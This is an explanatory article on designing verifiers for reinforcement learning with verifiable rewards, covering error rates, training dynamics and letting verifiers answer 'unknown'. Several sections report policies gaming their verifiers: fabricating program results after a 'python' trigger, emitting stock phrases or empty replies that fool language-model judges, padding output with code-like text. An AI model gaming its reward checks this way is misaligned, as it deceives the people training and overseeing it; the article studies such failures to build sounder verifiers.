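# Designing verifiers that reject some correct answers in order to accept fewer wrong ones

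## What a verifier does and the two ways it can be wrong

A verifier is a program or model that judges whether a proposed answer to a problem is correct. Researchers use verifiers to score AI models on benchmarks and, increasingly, to train them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model attempts a problem many times, a verifier judges each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to produce the accepted attempts.

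A verifier can go wrong by accepting an incorrect answer or by failing to accept a correct one, and a change that reduces one kind of error often increases the other. Conservative verifiers reject some correct answers in order to accept fewer incorrect ones. Designers face this choice mainly when checking mathematics problems that come with a reference answer, code that a verifier grades by running tests, and proofs written in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check.

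### Soundness and completeness

If a bag holds 36 marbles and 12 of them are red, what fraction is red? The reference answer to this school problem is 1/3. The simplest checker compares characters, so it accepts only "1/3" and rejects "12/36", which is the same number. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this pair of answers to show what a rule-based checker may get wrong.

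A verifier is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts every correct answer. The character checker is sound, provided the reference is right, but it is not complete. A more lenient checker might convert both fractions to decimals and round to two places. It would accept 12/36 and every other way of writing one third, but it would also accept 33/100, which is a different number. This checker is complete but not sound. *CoSineVerifier* (2025) contains a rule of this kind, which has a checking model treat 2.909 as a match for 32/11.

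Whether 2.909 is wrong depends on what the question requires, and both properties presuppose that someone has decided this. A pupil who reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes gets the right number by an invalid method. A verifier of final answers should accept it. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers* that accepting it is an error if the designer meant to reward valid reasoning.

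Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A verifier that rejects every answer is perfectly sound, because it never accepts an incorrect one, and a verifier that accepts every answer is perfectly complete, but both are useless.

A checker can avoid both kinds of error when it compares fractions it has parsed correctly. Two fractions a/b and c/d are equal exactly when a × d = b × c, so the checker can confirm that 12/36 equals 1/3 by multiplying out 12 × 3 = 36 × 1. But parsing can fail. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) lists cases in which two configurations of Math-Verify, a widely used open-source checker, reject 1/2 because a full stop follows it.

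Few working verifiers have either property exactly, so people measure how often each one fails. The wrong-acceptance rate, α, is the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, given that it is incorrect. The wrong-rejection rate, β, is the probability that the verifier does not accept an answer, given that it is correct. A verdict of "unknown" on a correct answer therefore counts towards β. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first define completeness and soundness without exceptions, then settle for high acceptance of correct solutions and low acceptance of incorrect ones, reasoning that neither models nor people judge informal work perfectly.

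Their version of soundness also covers answers from an adversary, a model that tries to get incorrect solutions accepted. This matters because a verifier's error rates depend on the answers it checks. The rounding checker has an α close to zero when pupils who get the marble problem wrong write 1/4 or 2/3, but its α is 1 for someone who has noticed the rounding and writes 33/100 every time.

### Why some verifiers cannot have both

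Cross-multiplication works because equality of fractions is a simple question. Other questions rule out a perfect verifier in principle.

No verifier can be sound, complete and certain to finish when the problems are statements of arithmetic, such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes", and the possible answers are "true" and "false". If one existed, anyone could settle any such statement by submitting "true" and reading the verdict. That would include any claim that a program eventually stops, because such claims can be translated into statements about whole numbers. But a program D could submit the claim "D stops" to the verifier and do the opposite of the verdict, running forever if the verifier accepts and stopping if it rejects. Either verdict would be wrong. A verifier for these problems that is sound and always finishes must therefore fail to accept some correct answers.

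Accepting "true" only where a formal proof exists does not avoid the problem. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent formal system that can carry out a certain amount of arithmetic has statements in its language that it can neither prove nor disprove (*Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013). The same entry explains that adding such a statement as an axiom produces another incomplete system. Checking a finished proof is much easier than deciding whether a statement is true, because a program can verify that each step follows the rules. This is why proof checkers like Lean's require the proof along with the claim.

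When answers can be more complex than fractions, a checker can't always tell whether two of them are equal. In 1968 the mathematician Daniel Richardson proved that no program can decide, for every formula in x from a class that includes π, sines, exponentials and absolute values, whether the formula always equals zero. Two formulas agree exactly when their difference is always zero, so a checker that compares formulas of this kind must give up, guess or run forever on some pairs.

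Programs can have too many possible inputs for a verifier to test them all. Suppose a model is asked for a program that reduces any fraction to lowest terms, and the verifier runs it on 12/36, 10/15 and 8/12. A program that stores those three results in a table and prints 1/1 for everything else will pass. Adding more tests does not eliminate the problem, because for any finite list of tests, some wrong program matches a correct one on every test but differs on another input. A verifier that checks only the test outputs cannot distinguish the two programs, so to be sound, meaning that it never accepts a wrong program, it would have to reject every program.

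In *On the reliability of programs*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra calculated how long exhaustive testing could take. His university's machine multiplied 27-bit numbers, so there were 2^54 possible multiplications. At 2^14 a second, trying each one once would have taken about 30,000 years. He concluded that one has to look inside the program and reason about its structure. Small tasks are an exception. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* explains that if a function has only finitely many inputs, testing all of them proves it correct. A program that reduces fractions with numerator and denominator between 1 and 100 has 10,000 inputs, which a computer can test quickly.

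### From verdicts to training

The policy is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over answers, and its pass rate on a problem is the probability that its answer is truly correct. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break one step of a common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), into four parts:

1. Sample a group of G answers to one problem from the policy.
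2. Score each answer with the verifier: reward 1 for acceptance, 0 otherwise.
3. Compute each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation: A = (r − mean) / sd.
4. Update the policy. For each answer there is a direction in which to shift the model's parameters that makes the answer more likely. The procedure multiplies that direction by the answer's advantage, averages over the group and takes a small step.

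Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Whether an answer is correct affects training only through the verifier's verdict.

Suppose the policy gives four answers to the marble problem: 1/3, 12/36, 1/4 and 2/3. The cross-multiplying checker returns the true rewards (1, 1, 0, 0). Their average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The character checker rejects 12/36 and returns (1, 0, 0, 0). The average drops to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 0.433.

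| Answer | Correct? | True reward | Advantage | Reward from character checker | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | yes | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 12/36 | yes | 1 | +1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 1/4 | no | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 2/3 | no | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |

The rejected correct answer has gone from +1 to −0.58, so the update now discourages it exactly as much as the two wrong ones. It also discourages the wrong answers less than it should and encourages the one accepted correct answer more. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the exact sizes depend on how one computes the standard deviation. Dividing the squared deviations by three instead of four gives 1.5 and −0.5, but 12/36 still gets the same value as 1/4.

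A wrong acceptance has the opposite effect. If a checker accepts 2/3 along with both correct answers, the rewards are (1, 1, 0, 1), and 2/3 gets an advantage of +0.58, so it is reinforced as strongly as 1/3. The two errors are symmetrical within a single group, but their effects differ over a whole training run.

When all the rewards in a group are equal, each one equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Implementations avoid dividing zero by zero by adding a small constant to the denominator or setting a minimum for it. If 12/36 had been the only correct answer among the four, the character checker would have returned (0, 0, 0, 0), and the policy would have learned nothing from solving the problem.

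### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

The harm from a wrong verdict depends on whether the verifier would give the same answer the same verdict next time. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) calls an error random if, given whether the answer is correct, it does not depend on anything else about the problem or the answer. A checker that loses one verdict in ten by chance and records each loss as a rejection has β = 0.1 for both 1/3 and 12/36, and β stays at 0.1 however the policy changes.

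A systematic error recurs because it depends on a property of the problem or the answer. The character checker, for example, rejects every unreduced fraction. If 30% of the policy's correct answers are unreduced fractions, β is 0.3, but it will fall to zero if the policy learns to reduce all its fractions. Wrong acceptances can be systematic too. Xin describes a checker that allows a relative difference of one part in ten thousand, so it accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000 but rejects 5,001 when the reference is 5,000.

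An exploitable error is a systematic wrong acceptance that the policy can produce often enough for training to reinforce it. For example, a checker that searches the answer for the characters "1/3" will accept "1/2, 1/3 or 1/4". If one in a hundred answers is a list like this, about one in thirteen groups of eight answers will contain one, and whenever other answers in the group fail, the update makes such lists more common. A flaw that only one answer in a billion would trigger is just as systematic, but it would almost never come up in training.

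### Youden's J and precision

Youden's J, a summary figure that recurs in work on verifiers, is the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of incorrect answers accepted, or 1 − α − β. A verifier that accepts 70% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones has J = 0.6. A perfect verifier has J = 1, and one that accepts everything or rejects everything has J = 0. A negative J means that incorrect answers pass more often than correct ones.

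When a verifier's errors are random, J is the expected difference in reward between a correct and an incorrect answer during training, because a correct answer earns 1 − β on average and an incorrect one earns α. Rad and colleagues show that dividing J by the standard deviation of the rewards gives the average gap in advantage between correct and incorrect answers. In the marble group, true rewards give a gap of 1 / 0.5 = 2. The character checker accepts one of the two correct answers and neither incorrect one, so J within the group is 0.5 and the gap is 0.5 / 0.433, or about 1.15. Correct answers still have the higher average advantage, but only 1/3 received any reward.

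Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. Unlike J, it depends on the pass rate. If 50 of 100 answers are correct, the checker that accepts 70% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones will accept 35 correct and 5 incorrect answers, for a precision of 87.5%. On a harder problem, where only 10 of the 100 are correct, it will accept 7 correct and 9 incorrect answers. Its precision falls to about 44%, while J stays at 0.6.

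J and precision can rank a pair of verifiers in opposite orders. A strict verifier that accepts 40% of correct answers and no incorrect ones has J = 0.4 and a precision of 100%. A lenient one that accepts 95% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones has J = 0.75, but its precision is 83% when half of the answers it checks are correct and 35% when a tenth are. Gupta and Joshi find that some work recommends precision to practitioners and some recommends J, and they list the disagreement as open.

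## How wrong acceptances and wrong rejections change training

The case for maximising J is based on a theory by Rad and colleagues about training with random errors. In that theory, any verifier with a positive J eventually trains the policy to answer correctly, and both kinds of error only slow training down. In later experiments with systematic errors, some policies stopped improving or lost nearly all their ability, and wrong acceptances caused almost all of these failures. The case for conservative verifiers depends on wrong acceptances doing more harm than wrong rejections, which is not true in every setting.

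### Random errors and the sign of J

Let w be the share of the policy's answers to one problem that are wrong, so that the pass rate is 1 − w. Rad and colleagues reduce the policy to a single adjustable number z, with w = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Raising z makes wrong answers more common. They then work out how fast training changes w:

1. Find how far an update moves z. Reinforcing a wrong answer pushes z up by 1 − w, and reinforcing a correct one pushes z down by w. The update multiplies each push by the answer's advantage. Wrong answers turn up with probability w and correct ones with probability 1 − w, so the average push is w(1 − w) times the difference between the average advantage of wrong answers and that of correct ones.
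2. Put in the difference. This is the gap in advantage described earlier, J/σ, with σ for the standard deviation of the rewards, so z falls at a rate proportional to w(1 − w)J/σ.
3. Convert z back into w. A small change in z changes w by w(1 − w) times as much.

Multiplying these together gives

dw/dt = −η (J/σ) w²(1 − w)²

where t counts training steps and η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides which way w moves. If J is positive, wrong answers die out. If J is zero, the policy has no reason to move in either direction, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. The equation also shows where learning is slow. The factor w²(1 − w)² is tiny when the policy almost always fails or almost always succeeds, and at w = 1 it is exactly zero, because a policy that never gives a correct answer has none to reinforce.

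The two error rates affect σ separately, which matters late in training, when w is close to zero. If the verifier accepts every correct answer (β = 0), almost all rewards are 1, so σ shrinks along with w. Dividing by this shrinking σ keeps the updates large, and w falls like 1/t². If the verifier rejects some correct answers at random, the rewards keep varying even when every answer is correct, so σ settles at √(β(1 − β)) and w falls only like 1/t. Training for ten times as many steps would reduce wrong answers to a hundredth of their earlier level in the first case, but only to a tenth in the second. In theory, a verifier that never rejects a correct answer is therefore better at this stage, even if it accepts some wrong ones.

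Noise can change the outcome of training as well as its speed. Many training runs add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Rad and colleagues show that w then settles at a level where the penalty balances the reward, and a smaller J generally leaves more wrong answers at that level. A run with a fixed number of steps may also end before a policy that learns slowly catches up. Some policies also tolerate less noise than expected from J. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that flipped the rewards for a random share of the questions. A Qwen model lost less than four points on a mathematics test with 40% of questions flipped, but a Llama model collapsed at 30%, where J was still 0.4.

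### A comparison at equal J

Rad and colleagues tested the theory on Python programming problems. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on about 10,000 problems, ran its programs against tests, and flipped the verdicts at random to produce chosen values of α and β. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps each, with eight answers per group and no penalty for diverging from the original model.

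The model solved 12.8% of the 594 validation problems before training. Training with unflipped verdicts raised this to 20.8%. Training at J = 0 left it almost unchanged at 13.4%, and training at J = −0.1 reduced it to 0.16%. These results match the prediction about the sign of J.

Two of the settings had the same J of 0.3. A strict verifier rejected 70% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, and the model reached 16.0%. A lenient verifier accepted every correct answer and 70% of wrong ones, and the model reached 14.6%. Wrong acceptances therefore did more harm, though the difference is about eight validation problems. J can't explain that difference because it was equal in both settings, but precision was at least higher for the verifier that produced the better model. At a pass rate of 12.8%, precision is 100% for the strict verifier and 17% for the lenient one.

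Rad and colleagues read the result as support for their late-time rates, but those rates imply the opposite, because the faster rate, 1/t², belongs to the lenient verifier. Their equation does explain the result when applied to the start of training. At a pass rate of 12.8%, the strict verifier accepts about 4% of all answers, so σ is about 0.19, while the lenient one accepts about 74%, so σ is about 0.44. Because J is the same for both, the smaller σ gives the strict verifier a gap in advantage 2.3 times as large. By the same formula, training is faster with the strict verifier at pass rates below 50% and with the lenient one above that.

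The equation assumes very large groups. With groups of eight, the strict verifier's lead at this pass rate shrinks to a factor of about 1.25, because 73% of its groups contain no accepted answer and so produce no update. This is closer to the modest difference Rad and colleagues found.

If this explanation is right, random wrong rejections should do more harm than random wrong acceptances on tasks that the policy mostly solves. Mitsuhashi and colleagues found some evidence for this in an experiment on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, where random wrong rejections did more damage (cited in Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026, *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*). Random errors therefore give only a weak argument for strictness, and it applies mainly to hard problems.

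### Systematic errors in an arithmetic task

The stronger argument comes from errors that a policy can learn to trigger. Egashira and colleagues planted such errors in an otherwise perfect verifier so they could track the policy's true accuracy throughout training. The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 steps using DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each step used 64 new problems and four answers to each.

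Some of the planted errors were random and others were systematic. The systematic wrong rejections depended on the layout or language of the policy's answer. The systematic wrong acceptances were of answers that were close to the true sum or contained a particular word. The table gives the share of 500 new sums that each model got right in a single attempt, averaged over 16 attempts.

| Verifier's error | Qwen3-1.7B (%) | OLMo3-7B (%) |
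|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that lack the marker | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true sum | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts answers within 100% of the true sum | 66.9 | 50.8 |
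| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The two random errors in the table both have J = 0.5. Wrong acceptances harm Qwen slightly more than wrong rejections do, but for OLMo wrong rejections are much more harmful. OLMo's pass rate reaches 90% with a perfect verifier, so it can be above 50% for much of training, and in that range a more lenient verifier is better according to the equation.

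Systematic wrong rejections mostly caused delay, which is Egashira and colleagues' term for accuracy that lags behind a run with a perfect verifier and then reaches a similar level. The policy first stops producing whatever the verifier rejects, then learns normally. A delayed run can still finish well short of the perfect-verifier run if training stops at a fixed step, as with OLMo's 84.6%.

In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. Both models normally answered in English, so β was close to 1 at the start and almost nothing earned a reward. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy then climbed. OLMo instead added repetitive English words to its answers, which caused the language-detection program to misclassify them. Both models learned, but later than usual.

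Accepting near misses had a worse effect. By about step 50 the verifier was accepting nearly every answer, so the rewards within a group were equal and the updates stopped. Egashira and colleagues call this a plateau, meaning that accuracy improves and then stalls below the level a perfect verifier would allow. Rewarding answers that opened with "Certainly" also led to a plateau. The policy learned to open with the word and then did mostly correct arithmetic, but a wrong sum after "Certainly" received the same reward as a correct one.

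With "python" the policy collapsed, meaning that its true accuracy fell during training. It wrote a short program and made up the result without running it, rather than just adding the word to its usual working. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, one made-up result was −33.054. Qwen's accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a perfect verifier. Training also removed an ability the model started with, as the share of sums it got right at least once in 16 attempts fell from 86% to 4%.

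The pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

### Why the starting error rate predicted neither outcome

Anyone who chose between these verifiers by measuring J before training would have picked the wrong one. The verifier that rejected English had a J close to 0, while the one that accepted "python" had a J close to 1 because the untrained models rarely used the word. Training then moved the models away from the answers that the first verifier wrongly rejected and towards those that the second wrongly accepted.

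A verifier with a lower starting α can do more damage than one with a higher starting α. Egashira and colleagues restricted the verifier that accepted near misses on both sides of the true sum to accept them on only one side. The new verifier accepted fewer wrong answers, yet training went worse, especially for OLMo. They suggest that the one-sided flaw taught the policy to overestimate or underestimate, whereas errors in the symmetric case had no consistent direction.

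To find out what does predict the outcome, they scored every answer from the untrained policy with a perfect verifier and averaged the advantages of the answers that contained a given trigger phrase. They call this average the phrase's conditional advantage. It is positive if answers with the phrase tend to be better than the rest of their group and negative if they tend to be worse. They then picked about 60 three-word phrases and trained one OLMo policy for each, with a verifier that accepted any answer containing that phrase.

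Phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse when they were common. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of answers at the start, and accuracy fell to 2% as the policy began repeating its instructions instead of solving the sum. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but appeared in only 5.9% of answers. In that case, the policy learned to give correct answers without the phrase and reached 89% accuracy. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage, such as "to the result", usually led to a plateau whether they were common or rare, because they spread along with correct working.

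So the damage depends on how often the policy already triggers the flaw and on what else the policy does in those cases. Measuring either requires a sample of the policy's answers. Measuring the second, the conditional advantage, also requires a reliable way to score those answers, which the designer lacks.

Training also improved when exploiting a flaw earned reward less reliably. When the verifier accepted answers containing "python" only 80% of the time, training was slow but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the policy never exploited the flaw and learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier, so a partial fix can remove most of the harm.

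Occasionally using a perfect verifier helped less consistently. Using one on every tenth step turned most of a plateau into a delay, but preventing the "python" collapse required one on every second step. In most of these runs, the policy kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working, which satisfied both verifiers.

### Policies trained against language-model judges

The flaws in the arithmetic experiments were artificial, but a similar collapse had already happened by accident. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) were training a policy with a language model as the verifier, which compared each answer with a reference. Partway through, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The policy had stopped solving the problems and was writing only a stock phrase of the kind that introduces a solution,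 which the verifier kept accepting. According to Gupta and Joshi, 94% of the policy's outputs were eventually one such phrase.

The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, agreed closely with people when marking 500 of a model's attempts to solve the problems. Its agreement score was 0.88, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. But when Zhao and colleagues submitted ten replies with no content, the judge accepted them 67% of the time on average. They then trained a smaller judge with 20,000 extra examples, each containing only the first sentence of a solution and labelled incorrect. This judge accepted the empty replies about 0.1% of the time, and its agreement with people was 0.90, so this fix, at least, did not require rejecting many correct answers. Gupta and Joshi note that it has been tested only on fixed answers, not in training.

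Similar accidents happened later. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which 5 of 10 training runs against a judge collapsed on mathematics problems, mostly into producing empty outputs. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI agents, describes an agent that learned to fill its actions with text resembling increasingly complex code, until the judging model wrongly accepted its output. The developers added a check on the style of the output, and the exploit stopped.

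A judge may have many flaws, and a policy will find only some of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which one a policy finds first. For each of 14 kinds of empty reply, they measured how often the policy produced it before training and how often the judge accepted it, and called the product of the two rates exposure. If a policy makes 256 attempts per step, 4% of them are one kind of empty reply, and the judge accepts half of those, that kind of reply earns about five rewards per step.

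Their main experiment had 36 runs with seven judges, and the policy exploited a flaw in 12 of them. In all 12, the policy first exploited the flaw with the highest exposure, but that flaw was the one the judge accepted most often in only 6. The judge's overall accuracy did not predict exploitation. Of two related judges compared on hard problems, the more accurate one (98% against 93%) was exploited in all three runs and the other in one.

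Blocking a flaw did not always protect the judge for long. When Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected the first pattern a policy had exploited, the policy took up a different pattern only 10 or 20 steps later than before. Newer judges are not uniformly safer. Of two models released in 2026 that Lyu and colleagues audited, one accepted a lone symbol as the answer to 85% of problems, and the other accepted none of the patterns more than 1.5% of the time.

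Exploits appeared only on hard problems, where the judges accepted about a fifth of all answers, compared with about two thirds on easy problems. Rarer rewards produce larger advantages, and Lyu and colleagues calculate that the advantage for an accepted exploit was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

A conservative verifier can therefore make training worse if it rejects more correct answers but still accepts an exploitable error, because wrong rejections also make rewards rare. Suppose a verifier becomes stricter and accepts 20% of answers instead of 40%, but still has one exploitable flaw. By the formula that Lyu and colleagues use, the advantage of an answer that exploits the flaw rises from about 1.15 to 1.87.

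### Where the asymmetry fails

Many wrong acceptances do little harm, because the policy cannot exploit them. Egashira and colleagues tested a verifier that accepted any answer whose length fell within a certain range, which policies had difficulty hitting. In most runs α stayed below 0.3 and learning was delayed, much as with random noise, although wide ranges and ranges near the policy's usual length did more damage. A policy may also never write the text that triggers a flaw. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never produced the trigger word "python", and it learned as if the verifier had been perfect. Gupta and Joshi also report little harm from a set of weak program tests, which inflated the training reward but left accuracy on other problems unchanged.

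Lyu and colleagues ran into this limit at the start. Only 19 of about 175,000 answers from their untrained policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, contained any of the 14 patterns. They had to plant the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on examples. The three runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps, though larger policies or longer runs might find flaws that theirs did not.

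*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports more reassuring results for ordinary judges. Its experiments used 12 imperfect judges to train models of up to 8 billion parameters on tasks that included health and finance questions, and only one pairing of a model and a judge clearly failed. But the experiments did not specifically test whether models exploited the judges. In the professional tasks, answers grew towards the length limit under every judge, and it is unclear from the data whether the added text was useful detail or padding that the judges rewarded.

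It is still unclear how much worse a wrong acceptance is, on average, than a wrong rejection. Arunkumar and colleagues tried to measure this on a task where a program can compute the true reward. The policy explains why an access-control rule allowed or blocked a request, and the reward depends on whether it cites the factors that decided the outcome. One flawed verifier did not penalize citing irrelevant factors, so the policy learned to cite nearly everything. Its score from that verifier reached 0.94 while its true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training with the true reward raised the true score to 0.87.

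In one comparison of verifiers that preferred the worse of two explanations equally often, those that scored too generously did 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too harshly. A second set of runs also showed more damage from generous scoring, but the uncertainty was too great to confirm the size of the difference. The comparison also doesn't separate the direction of the scoring errors from their source, because the harsh scoring came at least partly from random noise and the generous scoring from flaws that the policy could learn.

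Wrong rejections are mild only when the policy can avoid them. A model can switch from English to Chinese because it chooses the language of its answer, but it cannot change the subject of the question. If a verifier rejects every answer in some domain, for example every interval because it cannot parse them, the policy gets no updates there. Egashira and colleagues point out that training in such a domain can at best plateau. Neither more steps nor a policy that already solves the problems would help, because no correct answer would earn a reward.

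## Letting the verifier answer "unknown"

A verifier that cannot parse intervals cannot determine whether an interval is the correct answer. If it has only two verdicts, it must either reject all intervals or accept them all without checking. A third verdict, "unknown", separates answers the verifier found to be wrong from those it could not check. How much this helps depends on when the verifier returns "unknown" and what the trainer does with that verdict.

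### Where the verdict comes from

Verifiers often answer "unknown" because they could not finish the check. The *Call for Participation* for SV-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that prove programs correct or find bugs in them, counts a result as unknown if the tool cannot decide, crashes, or runs out of time or memory. The SAT Competition is for programs that work out whether a logical formula can be satisfied, and its *Output Format* requires them to print "UNKNOWN" whenever they cannot tell. A checker for Lean proofs may also decline any proof that uses a language feature it does not support, and a checker of final answers may fail to parse what the policy wrote.

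In all these cases, something visibly goes wrong. But a learned judge nearly always produces a verdict, so the designer has to decide how much confidence to require. Letting the judge be undecided is not enough. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that language-model judges too rarely use the undecided verdicts their instructions allow, including one for conflicting evidence. A confidence threshold misses some of these cases because nothing in the judge's output flags them. The paper therefore adds a separate controller that decides whether to release each verdict.

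### When "unknown" is the cheapest verdict

Choosing between a verdict and no verdict is an old problem. *Cherry-pick Override* traces the standard solution to Chow's work on character recognition in 1957, and the usual reference is his 1970 paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections. Let q be the probability that an answer is correct. A wrong acceptance costs A, a wrong rejection costs R, and an unknown costs d whether or not the answer is correct. The expected costs are then:

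- accept: (1 − q)A
- reject: qR
- unknown: d

Accepting has a lower expected loss than answering unknown when (1 − q)A < d, or q > 1 − d/A. Rejecting has a lower expected loss than answering unknown when qR < d, or q < d/R. Between these limits, answering unknown has the lowest expected loss. If A = 20, R = 1 and d = 0.5, the verifier should accept when q is above 0.975 and reject when q is below 0.5.

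| q | Cost of accepting | Cost of rejecting | Cost of unknown | Best verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.5 | accept |
| 0.96 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.5 | unknown |
| 0.70 | 6 | 0.70 | 0.5 | unknown |
| 0.30 | 14 | 0.30 | 0.5 | reject |

With only two verdicts, the verifier should accept when q exceeds A/(A + R), or about 0.952. Adding "unknown" therefore makes acceptance slightly stricter and rejection much rarer. If the penalty d for answering "unknown" is above AR/(A + R), also about 0.952 here, the two limits cross and "unknown" is never the best choice.

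If the trainer sends unknowns to a slower checker that is always right, the penalty d for an unknown represents the resources one check uses. If the trainer instead scores unknowns as rejections, an unknown carries the same penalty as a rejection, qR, so adding the third verdict has no effect.

The rule also needs a good estimate of q. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, distinguish two properties of a confidence score. A score is calibrated if it matches the fraction of answers that are correct, so that 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are correct. It ranks well if correct answers score higher than incorrect ones. If a policy is right 70% of the time, a judge that gives every answer 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but under the limits above it would answer unknown every time. The rule would also reject every answer from a judge that scores correct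 answers 0.3 and wrong ones 0.2, even though that judge ranks them perfectly.

A designer can still use a judge that ranks well by choosing its cutoff from labelled examples. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) does this with the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to bound a proportion from a sample, and guarantees a maximum error rate among the verdicts the judge issues. The observed error rate stayed at or below the target in every configuration tested. However, strict targets need many labels. To be 95% confident that at most 2.5% of acceptances are wrong, a designer needs 119 labelled acceptances with no errors.

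### Why the limits drift during training

Like α and β, an estimate of q can go out of date as training changes the policy's answers. Suppose a judge accepts 1,000 answers, of which 980 are correct, and 10 of the 20 wrong ones share a pattern. If training makes that pattern ten times as common and changes nothing else, the judge accepts 1,090 answers, and the share that are correct falls from 98% to about 90%. The judge's confidence in each answer no longer justifies accepting it, even though that confidence hasn't changed.

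*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives the conditions under which reward rises while correctness falls against a fixed verifier. It shows that what a trainer observes during training is in general insufficient to detect the accepted errors, or to guarantee fewer of them without losing correct answers. The paper's remedy is to use audits to get more information about whether answers are correct. In its experiments, auditing only some of the answers reduced accepted errors and increased correctness. The correction works only if it is stronger than the pull of the verifier's reward towards errors. A trainer who relies on Chow's rule likewise needs labels that do not come from the verifier, to keep re-estimating q on the policy's current answers.

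### What a trainer can do with an unknown

The answers in the earlier marble group were 1/3, 12/36, 1/4 and 2/3. If the checker handles only fractions in lowest terms, it returns "unknown" for 12/36. The trainer can then score the unknown as zero, leave that answer out of the group, drop the whole problem, or run a check that uses more resources.

| Answer | Correct? | Score zero | Leave out | Drop problem | Costlier check |
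|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | yes | +1.73 | +1.41 | no update | +1 |
| 12/36 | yes | −0.58 | no update | no update | +1 |
| 1/4 | no | −0.58 | −0.71 | no update | −1 |
| 2/3 | no | −0.58 | −0.71 | no update | −1 |

For the "leave out" column, the remaining rewards are (1, 0, 0), with an average of 1/3 and a standard deviation of about 0.471.

**Scoring "unknown" as zero** pushes the policy towards answers that the verifier can check. Like any systematic rejection of correct answers, this does little harm only if the policy can avoid the rejection, for example by writing 1/3 instead of 12/36.

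**Leaving the answer out** avoids penalizing correct answers that the checker cannot read, but it also avoids penalizing wrong ones. Suppose the checker accepts 1/3 and 12/36, rejects 1/4, and cannot read a fourth answer, which is wrong. Scoring the fourth answer zero would give it an advantage of −1. Leaving it out gives it no penalty, while 1/4 gets an advantage of −1.41.

Unknowns can then become more common without earning any reward. For example, a policy might have one adjustable score each for correct, wrong and unknown answers, where a higher score makes that kind more likely. Omitting unknowns raises the score for correct answers, lowers the score for wrong ones by the same amount on average, and leaves the score for unknowns unchanged. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the share of unknowns grows whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones, as they do on hard problems.

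**Dropping the problem** avoids a distorted group but wastes a lot of data. If each answer has a 10% chance of being unknown, 57% of groups of eight will contain at least one unknown and be dropped. The dropped problems are mostly of the kinds that the verifier handles badly, so the policy trains least on those.

**A more intensive check** gives the right update if the second checker is right. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* sends uncertain cases to a second mode of evaluation, so it reaches a verdict on more of them than a judge that only abstains. *VeriCUA* (2026) trains a judge of agents that operate graphical interfaces to decide when to gather more evidence. It rewards correct verdicts more and penalizes wrong ones more when the judge skips the extra step, and it gives unresolved cases the lowest reward of all. Under this scheme the judge should never stop at "unknown", which makes sense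 only because it can investigate further. Trainers can also consult a second checker after a rejection to recover correct answers that the first one rejected.

### Answers cut off at the length limit

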